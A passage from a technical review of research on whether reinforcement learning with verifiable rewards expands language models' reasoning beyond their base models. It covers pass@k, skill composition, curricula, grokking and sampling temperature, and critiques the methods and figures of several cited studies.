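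### The overtraining objection

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 tells us little about whether a model has learned anything new, because standard training spends most of its updates where pass@256 can't improve. For one problem, the benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k:

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

The derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, this is 256 when p = 0 and practically zero when p = 1/8. If one of eight training samples is correct and we take 1/8 as the success rate, pass@256 already exceeds 99.9999%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1, but it can also concentrate the model on fewer solutions and make it lose rare successes on other problems.

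Their training run fits this account. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained separate models, each on prompts with a particular number of successes in eight samples. Training only on prompts with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Training on prompts with more successes tended to lower it.

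Ordinary GRPO couldn't learn from such prompts, because all the advantages would be zero. This experiment instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean, so the update made the sampled wrong responses less likely. If a wrong token's probability falls from 90% to 80%, the combined probability of all other tokens rises from 10% to 20%, and a correct token among them can become more likely even if the model never sampled it.

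This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to lower pass@256, but weaker evidence that the model learned to solve problems the base model couldn't. If training raises a success rate from 0.1% to 1%, pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%, but the base model could already have solved the problem with a few thousand attempts. A prompt with no successes in eight samples also isn't necessarily hard. With a success rate of 5%, about two thirds of eight-sample groups contain no success. Chen and colleagues also ran each setting only once, on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

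The paper's practical method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to prompts with no successes, some to prompts with one to three, and none to the rest. The table compares its pass@256, in percent, with that of REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
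| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Boundary gating also raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks, for example from 24.4% to 37.1% on Minerva. On the first three, it preserved the base model's pass@256 but did not raise it. The 10-point gain on AIME corresponds to three more problems solved out of 30.

### Rare successes and pass@k inversion

*Pass@k inversion* means that training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes it to "boundary" prompts, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. A group of eight responses to such a prompt often contains no correct one, so GRPO has little to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates on easier prompts can make the rare correct solutions even rarer, and the model may stop producing them before training has sampled them often enough to preserve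 them.

Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, draws eight samples from the base model for each prompt. It uses ordinary GRPO training on prompts where at least one sample is correct, and replaces the GRPO update with a KL penalty toward the base model on the rest. On competition problems, Zhou reports a pass@256 of 73.0% with anchoring, 68.3% with GRPO alone and 69.1% for the base model.

These numbers may be unreliable. All eight scores for the base model and the first GRPO run, at k = 1 and k = 256 on two benchmarks, match Yue and colleagues' published results to the decimal. Zhou describes using a larger batch than theirs, and independent training runs would almost never agree so exactly. Zhou's paper also reports an average of 201 lost prompts overall in its diagnostic study but 654 among boundary prompts alone, which is impossible because the boundary prompts are a subset of the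 total.

The explanation has some independent support. Of the 152 problems that Chen and colleagues' trained model no longer solved, the base model had solved 120 in at most four of 256 attempts. Some of those losses are sampling noise, but problems the base model rarely solves do seem especially likely to be lost.

Chen and colleagues concentrate training on prompts without successes, while Zhou keeps the model's behavior on those prompts from changing and continues to train on easier ones. If both remedies work, continued training on easier prompts can't always be harmful. A direct comparison in the same setup would help show which updates cause the losses.

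### When a pass@1 gain must have a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, asks when a loss on some problems is unavoidable. The model in the paper has a fixed set of strategies shared across all prompts. Strategy j solves prompt x with probability q_xj, and the policy chooses strategy j with probability w_j, so the success rate on prompt x is

p_x = Σ_j w_j · q_xj

Training changes only the weights w. Suppose strategy A solves 80 of 100 prompts and strategy B solves only the other 20. A base model that chooses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. Training that raises A's share to 98% gives the following results.

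| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 78.8% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

The probabilities of the strategies sum to 1, so A can gain only what B loses. Liu proves that if each strategy has some prompts that only it can solve, any increase in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. More generally, such a loss is unavoidable exactly when the prompts can be given positive weights that make all strategies equal in value. In the example, a weight of 1 for A's prompts and 4 for B's gives each strategy a value of 80.

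If one strategy is at least as good as every other on all prompts, moving probability to it doesn't lower the success rate on any prompt. This can also be true when each strategy is the best on some prompt. In Liu's example, three strategies are each best on one prompt, but moving probability to a strong all-round strategy leaves the success rate unchanged on one prompt and raises it on the other two.

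The trained model can do worse than the base model on one prompt without the average pass@k curves crossing. Guaranteeing a crossing requires a second assumption, that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the base model's hardest prompts. Under that assumption, training makes those prompts even harder, and they determine average pass@k at very large k.

Liu's subtitle, *Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price*, therefore overstates the theorem. Liu's model also holds each strategy's success rates fixed, so training can't improve a strategy or build a new one. The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of solvable problems depends on that assumption. The paper's only comparison with a trained language model uses Zhou's numbers, so the comparison adds no independent evidence.

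### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model may reach a correct answer by luck. If the base model does this more often than the trained model, pass@k exaggerates the base model's ability. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts and read the responses that reached correct answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained model |
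|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Each entry gives the number of these problems with at least one chain of reasoning found to be correct. The base model's AIME count leaves out one ambiguous case. The programming results are also evidence against luck as a general explanation, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by accident.

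The hand-checked samples are small, though, and don't include Minerva, where the 32-billion-parameter base model had its 9-point lead. Judging the reasoning is also difficult. The paper prints two responses as examples of correct base-model reasoning, and one of them adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then uses 805 where the correct sum is 905. The mistakes cancel, so the response still reaches the right answer, 73.

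A stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both its answer and its written reasoning (chain of thought) are correct. Wen and colleagues proposed it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), where they argue that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning.

The choice of metric can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly in 2% of attempts, but with correct reasoning in only 0.2%, while a trained model answers correctly in 1% of attempts, always with correct reasoning. At k = 128, the base model scores 92% on ordinary pass@k and the trained model scores 72%. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, the base model scores 23% and the trained model still scores 72%.

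However, the stricter metric depends on the judge, and the judge's mistakes accumulate as k grows. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of the flawed solutions it sees has a 72% chance of accepting at least one of 128 flawed solutions.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted any response with at least one correct boxed answer, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of what looks like better reasoning after training is therefore better presentation of the answer.

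### Low perplexity does not make a response likely

To test whether the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, Yue and colleagues measured *perplexity*. For a response of T tokens, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

Researchers picked two AIME problems at random and drew 16 responses to each from the base Qwen2.5-7B and from its trained version. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens in a response higher probability, and it is 1 when every token has probability 1. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses. The researchers concluded that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution.

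Two problems are far too few to support that conclusion, and perplexity is the wrong measure for it. The probability of a whole T-token response is PPL^(−T), so at a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The base model's own responses are individually just as improbable, so the comparison shows only that the trained model's text looks typical of the base model, not that the base model is likely to produce it.

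Averaging over tokens can also hide a crucial step that the base model is very unlikely to take. Suppose 999 tokens in a response each have a probability of 0.9, and the token that begins the crucial idea has a probability of one in a million. The base model would almost never produce that token, yet the perplexity of the response is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9.

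Wu and colleagues measured perplexity on solutions written by two stronger models. For olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions fell from 1.41 under the starting model to 1.28 under ProRL. Even this small drop makes a 1,000-token response about 10⁴² times as likely.

The claim that every trained response was already likely under the base model has the least support of the three, and repeated sampling can't settle it either. When a base model solves a problem within 128 attempts, it can produce a correct solution, but this doesn't show that it could have produced the trained model's particular solution.

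Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a model's internal activations instead. They took 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from one reinforcement learning run, inserted arithmetic errors into the model's solutions, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the activations. For one type of error, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance, with no clear trend. The same method could distinguish early from late checkpoints using activations at the final answer, but barely using those at the reasoning steps.

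Bangera and Gupta take this as evidence that training changes which answers the model gives but not how it reasons. The evidence is narrow because they tested only how the model represents a few arithmetic errors, and pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9% (121 to 124 of 128 problems). That rise can't prove that the knowledge was already in the model, though they say it does. They also never measured the untrained model, because their earliest checkpoint already had 200 steps of training.

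### Learning from a teacher's responses

*Distillation* trains a model to imitate the responses of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its R1 model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. This fits the coverage account, because a distilled model learns from the stronger model's solutions and doesn't have to sample them itself first. But distillation and reinforcement learning used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

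Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with DAPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks. The DAPO model solved more than the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 but fewer on the other four. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored higher than the fine-tuned model with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%).

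## When training reaches problems the base model could not solve

Repeated sampling measures a base model's limits before training, but those limits can change during training. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, so it gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the full problem in about one attempt in three.

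The table gives the chance of getting a whole solution right when each step succeeds or fails independently.

| Reliability of each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | about one in a billion |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

If a model gets each step right 50% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight responses contain a success on three-step problems. On thirty-step problems practically none do, because only about one response in a billion is correct. Once training on the three-step problems has raised the per-step reliability to 90%, 29% of groups on the thirty-step problems contain a success. Training on the short problems first therefore means the algorithm never has to find a one-in-a-billion response.

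This works only if the long problems use the same steps as the short ones and the model can already combine steps. It doesn't help when a step is missing. If a solution takes ten steps and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one of them, perfecting the other nine still leaves the chance of a full solution at about one in a million.

### Practising single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this collapse of long solutions the multiplicative barrier. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They then tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. They report that the trained models solved chains their starting models had failed, and that success on a whole problem correlated with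 the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Whether this counts as a new capability depends on their definition of "unsolvable". They call a problem unsolvable if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate compatible with no successes in 128 samples. In their worked example, the success rate on each of five steps improves from 0.3 to 0.7, which raises the success rate for the whole solution from 0.24% to 16.8%. They write that a rate of 0.24% produces no successes in 128 attempts, but it has a 27% chance of producing at least one, and about 1,230 attempts would give a 95% chance. The example therefore describes a seventyfold gain in efficiency on a problem that the base model could already solve with a moderate number of samples. With twenty steps, the same improvement per step would raise the success rate from about 3 in 100 billion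 to 0.08%, and no realistic number of samples from the base model could make up that difference.

Wang and colleagues also observed what they call capability erosion. Average accuracy rose, but the models got worse at some individual problems, including some of the single-step problems they were being trained on.

### Learning to combine skills

A model can perform each step reliably and still fail to combine the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names such as func_16. They showed the model each function's definition while collecting correct solutions, then deleted the definitions before fine-tuning on those solutions, so the model had to memorize what each function did. In a second stage, they trained it further on one set of functions, still without showing the definitions,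 and kept a separate set for testing combinations.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero | near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

The model trained on single functions applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If a chain of three were just three separate applications, it would have succeeded 73% of the time, but it almost never did. It had not learned to work out the inner function and feed the result to the outer one. Training on pairs taught it to do this, and it then did so with functions absent from its training pairs and on deeper chains. The skill carried over only partly, though. If errors were independent, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 51% on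 triples, and the model reached about half of that.

The habit also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. A model that had separately learned the basic skills of Countdown scored 35% on three-level problems after reinforcement learning on strings alone.

Yuan and colleagues present these results as proof that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. The gain on triples is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting model's accuracy on them was already 5%, high enough for repeated sampling to find correct answers. They report stronger evidence from the harder combinations, where pass@k rose substantially from near zero. The model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs ended at 15%, so having correct examples wasn't enough by itself.

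*OMEGA* (2025) describes a similar failure in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought a model above 69% on each, but in almost all cases the model failed on problems that needed both. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result from single-step training, possibly because their long problems repeat one kind of operation in an ordinary expression, which general-purpose models already know how to evaluate from start to finish. Yuan and colleagues' model, by contrast, had just been fine-tuned on answers that applied a single function.

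Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills or only extend its existing ability to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the problems chain several calculations over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations produced large gains if the earlier fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Without those examples, it produced no gains, even though the model could do each calculation separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

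Coverage may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model sometimes solved by itself. A model that has never combined two calculations may almost never complete a chain of three to five, which leaves reinforcement learning with no correct answers to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% by 40 million tokens. On easier functions, which leave the length of the string unchanged, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning. The warm-up produced most of the improvement in both cases.

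Training on combinations also helps larger models on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing training problems so that the answer to the first is an input to the second. With such pairs in the training data, accuracy on chains of three problems was 69.4% instead of 40.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78.4% instead of 58.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both figures in each comparison come from reinforcement learning, and even the lower ones are above 40%, so the results don't show what the base model could reach. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combinations.

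### Which skills the model needs first

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) investigates what a model must already know. It uses thousands of invented biographies, so that no answer could come from pretraining. Some questions require facts the model has memorized, others require facts in the prompt, and combined questions require both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a publication's new chief editor, the model has to read the editor's name in the prompt, then recall who the editor's business partner is and what that person does.

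Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B either on two separate skills or directly on questions that combine them, and tested both versions on combined questions before any reinforcement learning. The version trained on combined questions got 90.3% right when the question followed a familiar chain of relations, but only 18.4% when it involved a relation that no training question had used. The version trained on separate skills got 35.2% right on the familiar chains and 24.1% on the questions with a new relation.

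Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the version with separate skills, on both familiar and unfamiliar relations. Versions with only one of the two skills failed to generalize. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 10% or 20% of the combined questions, which gave them about the same starting accuracy as the separate-skills version, but reinforcement learning improved these models almost not at all. A base model's success rate therefore doesn't fully determine what training can achieve, because two models may solve the same number of problems, one with a method that extends to other problems and the other by recalling familiar patterns.

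Cheng and colleagues drew up to 512 samples per question to test whether the starting models could match their versions trained with reinforcement learning. The model fine-tuned on combined questions nearly matched its trained version by 32 samples. The model with separate skills was still well behind at 512, at every level of novelty. Drawing 512 samples is a more demanding test than drawing the 128 common in this literature, though a few thousand might still narrow the gap.

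Training also changed the kind of errors the model made. Among questions that the separate-skills model got wrong both before and after training, 86% of the original errors came from misreading facts in the prompt, and the first error came on average less than a fifth of the way along the chain. After training, 70% of the errors came from failing to remember facts, and the first error came almost three quarters of the way along. The model had learned to connect facts from the prompt with facts from memory.

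Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much prior exposure is enough. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic word problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. Most problems were set in one context, such as a zoo, and required up to 20 operations. A small share were set in a second context, such as a school, and required only two operations. The researchers varied this share and then applied reinforcement learning to both contexts at every level of difficulty.

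When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed in that context. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model didn't need examples of hard problems in the second context because it could apply the method for long problems from the first. If the share refers to tokens, though, 1% is still about 100 million of the 10 billion used in pretraining, and a specialized topic in a real pretraining corpus may have far fewer.

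### New combinations in Countdown

In Countdown, the player is given several numbers and must use each one once, with any of the four arithmetic operations, to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, replaced the numbers in each solution with letters to get its pattern, such as A/B + C. This let them separate solving longer puzzles from combining known operations in a new pattern, which other studies often mix. They also built puzzles by choosing a pattern first and then finding numbers for it. The usual method draws random expressions and keeps those with suitable results, which favours addition so heavily that average scores mostly measure performance on the simplest patterns.

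They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers. The table gives pass@32 after training.

| Model | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (untrained) | 6 numbers (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 3B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 7B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The figures are somewhat favourable because Park and colleagues discarded unstable runs and used the 7B model's best checkpoint instead of its last. They also tested six-number puzzles on only one run per model size.

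To test whether the model could learn new patterns, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C and every four-number pattern built on it from the training puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns, first the short one and then the longer ones. The base model could already write such expressions, but it rarely wrote them for the puzzles they solve, even with 512 times the training budget. The researchers conclude that it had at most a very weak sense of when to use them. This is some of the better evidence that training can produce a correct response the base model hardly ever would, because they gave the base model a large budget and looked at its individual responses. It also shows how narrow the advance can be, since the base model could already use every operation and write every pattern, and training taught it when to use each one.

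Some patterns remained difficult. On four-number puzzles with a division at the top level, the 1.5B model answered correctly 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% when it divided a three-number expression by a single number, and 61% when it divided a single number by a three-number expression, as in A/(B − C/D). The model writes from left to right, so in the last case it must commit to the division before it has worked out the divisor. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck. For the 7B model the three figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, so the problem is smaller in the larger model. The simple product of step reliabilities misses this effect because it treats a step as equally hard wherever it occurs.

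### Problems at the edge of competence

The choice of training problems matters as much as the model's prior skills. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained their small models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems the model trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, where the base model failed often but not always, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest reported gain was 42%, and the gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or much too hard. A response counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer were right, so lucky guesses can't account for the improvement.

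Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's *edge of competence*. They advise developers to train on problems that the model usually fails in a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many, and to select new problems in the same way as the model improves. Problems that were too hard in the first round can become suitable in the second, as in the example with thirty steps.

They also argue that their result reconciles the two sides of the debate, because Yue and colleagues used mathematics and programming benchmarks that pretraining already covers well. This explains only part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues designed their base model to score close to 100% at pass@128 on the familiar problems, so it had little room to improve. But the base model in Yue and colleagues' own training run failed on almost a third of the test problems, which left plenty of room for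 improvement, and pass@256 still fell.

A higher pass@128 may also mean only that the trained model needs fewer attempts to solve problems the base model could already solve. If training raised pass@128 from 5% to 47% on a set of equally hard problems, the base model could reach 47% with about 1,600 attempts per problem.

Training on supervised examples before reinforcement learning can give a model successes it would otherwise have to find by chance, and reinforcement learning can then build on them. One way to do this is *mid-training*, which continues pretraining on a narrower set of data. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of estimated computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. In that range, pass@1 was highest when reinforcement learning got 20% of the computation. On harder problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving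 reinforcement learning 80% worked better, and mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

### From no successes to full marks

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Players of the original game draw their factories, so Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories. They also wrote new puzzles, which no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours.

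Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles in this family (128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles), so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. GRPO made no progress when only complete solutions were rewarded. The researchers then gave partial credit for the fraction of test tapes that a factory sorted correctly. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01% by one of the paper's figures and below 1% by another.

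From that checkpoint, Sun and colleagues switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the whole family of problems. They call this kind of jump *grokking*, meaning sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

The low success rate helps explain the long plateau. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 responses each, for a total of 768. At a success rate of 0.01%, a complete solution appears about once every 13 steps, and at 0.1% one appears in most steps. Each success makes the next slightly more likely, and this kind of growth looks flat for a long time before it rises sharply, as in the equations of Rad and colleagues. Partial credit mattered because it raised the success rate from practically zero to a level where the model occasionally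 solved a puzzle.

This is the clearest case in which training passed the limit measured by repeated sampling. But the base model had only 128 attempts per puzzle and no feedback, while training drew more than 400,000 responses and learned from a score for every tape. A fairer comparison would let the base model use the same partial scores to guide a search. The starting model had also already been post-trained, so the experiment shows what another round of post-training can do to a small model.

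The recipe doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. On the first family, storing successful solutions and reusing them in later groups led to an earlier take-off but slowed the final stage of improvement. Showing the model its failed test cases also led to an earlier take-off but made training less stable.

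Some easier puzzles could replace the partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target family. One intermediate family required tapes that match a pattern of colours, much like the target, and training on it led to near-complete mastery of the target. The other required reading the colours as binary digits and comparing the number with a threshold, and after training on it the model's success rate on the target stayed low. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide for ordering a curriculum, because the easier problems have to contain the steps that the harder ones need.

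A second experiment tested how far such learning generalizes. The model was trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, on problems covering six separate features, such as gravity or a rotating container. After about 200 steps with little progress, its success rate jumped to 70%. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems in several unseen pairings of these features, compared with almost none before training. It solved less than 10% of problems with much harder settings, and its success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as a path that repeats exactly. Sun and colleagues point out that two features of a simulation can often be combined by joining two pieces of code. Combining two skills in mathematics more often takes a new idea, which may be why the model did better here than the models in *OMEGA*.

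### When easy problems teach a shortcut

A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model uses a general method or a trick that works only on easy problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem with the trick in 30% of attempts and with the general method in 10%. The exact optimum under a KL penalty keeps the relative probabilities of correct responses the same, so a model that now always succeeds would use the general method in 25% of attempts. Training on the easy problem would therefore also help on harder problems where the trick fails.

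Actual training can have the opposite effect, because updates from small groups tend to make rarer correct responses less likely. The general method can then fall below its original 10% while accuracy on the easy problems keeps rising. The key in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text games was such a trick. Whether easy problems lead to harder ones therefore depends on both the number of successes and the methods that produce them.

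Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that shortcuts matter even before reinforcement learning starts. Their models wrote programs from 119 basic operations on grids of numbers. A handful of fine-tuning examples that no shortcut could solve taught the models to combine operations, while ten times as many examples that allowed a shortcut had no effect. Reinforcement learning afterwards preserved this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations, at least when measured with 64 samples. By contrast, *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues found gains on longer chains. The tasks may explain the difference, since choosing among 119 operations leaves many more ways to go wrong than applying the functions named in a prompt.

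One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues could do so because their synthetic problems come with a complete list of correct steps. They used the reward

R = α · R_out + (1 − α) · R_pv

where R_out is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_pv is the fraction of steps that are correct. Giving the steps most of the weight, with α = 0.2, worked best among the mixtures, and process rewards improved pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4% to 5%. A stricter version, which paid for a correct answer only when every step was right, also helped. Most real tasks have no list of correct steps, so a developer would need a second model to judge them, and that model can be wrong.

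### Long runs, agents and frontier models

Most of these experiments used small models and tasks made for the purpose. The best-known attempt to get similar gains from a long run on a broad mixture of problems is ProRL, whose full title says that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Sun and colleagues cite its success on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where its base model did poorly. But in Wu and colleagues' larger comparison, both versions of ProRL lost more questions than they gained. The second version gained twelve more questions than the first but also lost twelve more, so the net loss was the same.

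Models that act over several rounds, called agents, might benefit more from training, since each round can build on information from the one before. PASS@(k,T) extends pass@k to agents by limiting the number of rounds T as well as the number of attempts k. Limiting only k would make comparisons unfair, because an agent that takes more rounds per attempt uses more computation. In the study that introduced the measure, the trained agent solved 251 of 300 problems and the base agent solved 243.

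A difference of eight problems, or 2.7 percentage points, is small, and its statistical significance depends on how many problems only one of the two agents solved. If the trained agent solved everything the base agent did plus eight more, chance would produce a result that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If it gained 20 problems and lost 12, the difference would still be eight, but chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 22% of the time. Either way, the base agent could already solve 81% of the problems, so training can have added only a little to what it could solve on this set.

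For the largest models, outsiders usually can't make this comparison because they can't sample the base model. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5 on their tasks in 2025, it was the only model to make real progress on the medium Manufactoria puzzles. But they could test only the finished product, so its lead may come from better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both. Similarly, results from 2026 in which frontier models solved open mathematical problems show that the finished systems can produce new proofs, but not whether the ability came from training or the base model. To find out, a developer would have to sample the base model many thousands of times on each of the same problems, with the same tools and checker.

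## What temperature and prompts can change

Practice on easier problems can gradually raise a model's success rate on hard ones. A developer can also try to raise that rate immediately by sampling the same model differently. Adjusting the temperature or the prompt is the simplest way to do this because neither changes the weights.

### One unlikely token in a long solution

The sampling software divides every score z by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

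P_T(token i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Sampling at temperature T makes each token's probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so raising the temperature can make an unlikely token almost as probable as the tokens ranked above it, but never more probable.

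Suppose that every token is a choice between two options. A correct solution needs one unlikely token, with a probability of 0.01, and n routine tokens, with a probability of 0.99 each. Raising T from 1 to 2 means taking the square root of both options' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. The unlikely token's probability rises to

√0.01 / (√0.01 + √0.99) ≈ 0.091

and each routine token's probability falls to about 0.909. The unlikely token is now 9.13 times as probable as before, while each routine token is only 0.918 times as probable. Doubling the temperature therefore helps only if 9.13 · 0.918^n is greater than 1, which means that n must be below about 26.

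The table gives the probability of the whole solution.

| Routine tokens | T = 1 throughout | T = 2 throughout | T = 2 at the unlikely token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| 25 | 0.78% | 0.83% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.37% | 0.0006% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 0.007% | about 10⁻²⁰% | 0.06% |

In this example, the best uniform temperature for a solution with n routine tokens is log 99 / log n, at which the model picks the less likely option once in every n + 1 choices on average. This temperature is about 2 for 10 routine tokens, 1 for 99, and 0.74 for 500. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.74 makes the 500-token solution about eleven times as likely, even though it needs an unlikely token. Raising the temperature at every token suits short responses, but long ones need randomness at the few tokens that decide whether the solution works.

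Raising the temperature is riskier with real vocabularies because they contain so many unlikely tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and 10,000 useless tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At T = 2, the right token's probability falls to 9%, because taking square roots greatly increases the tiny probabilities relative to the large one. Min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the most likely one, would remove the useless tokens.

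### Success rates at different temperatures

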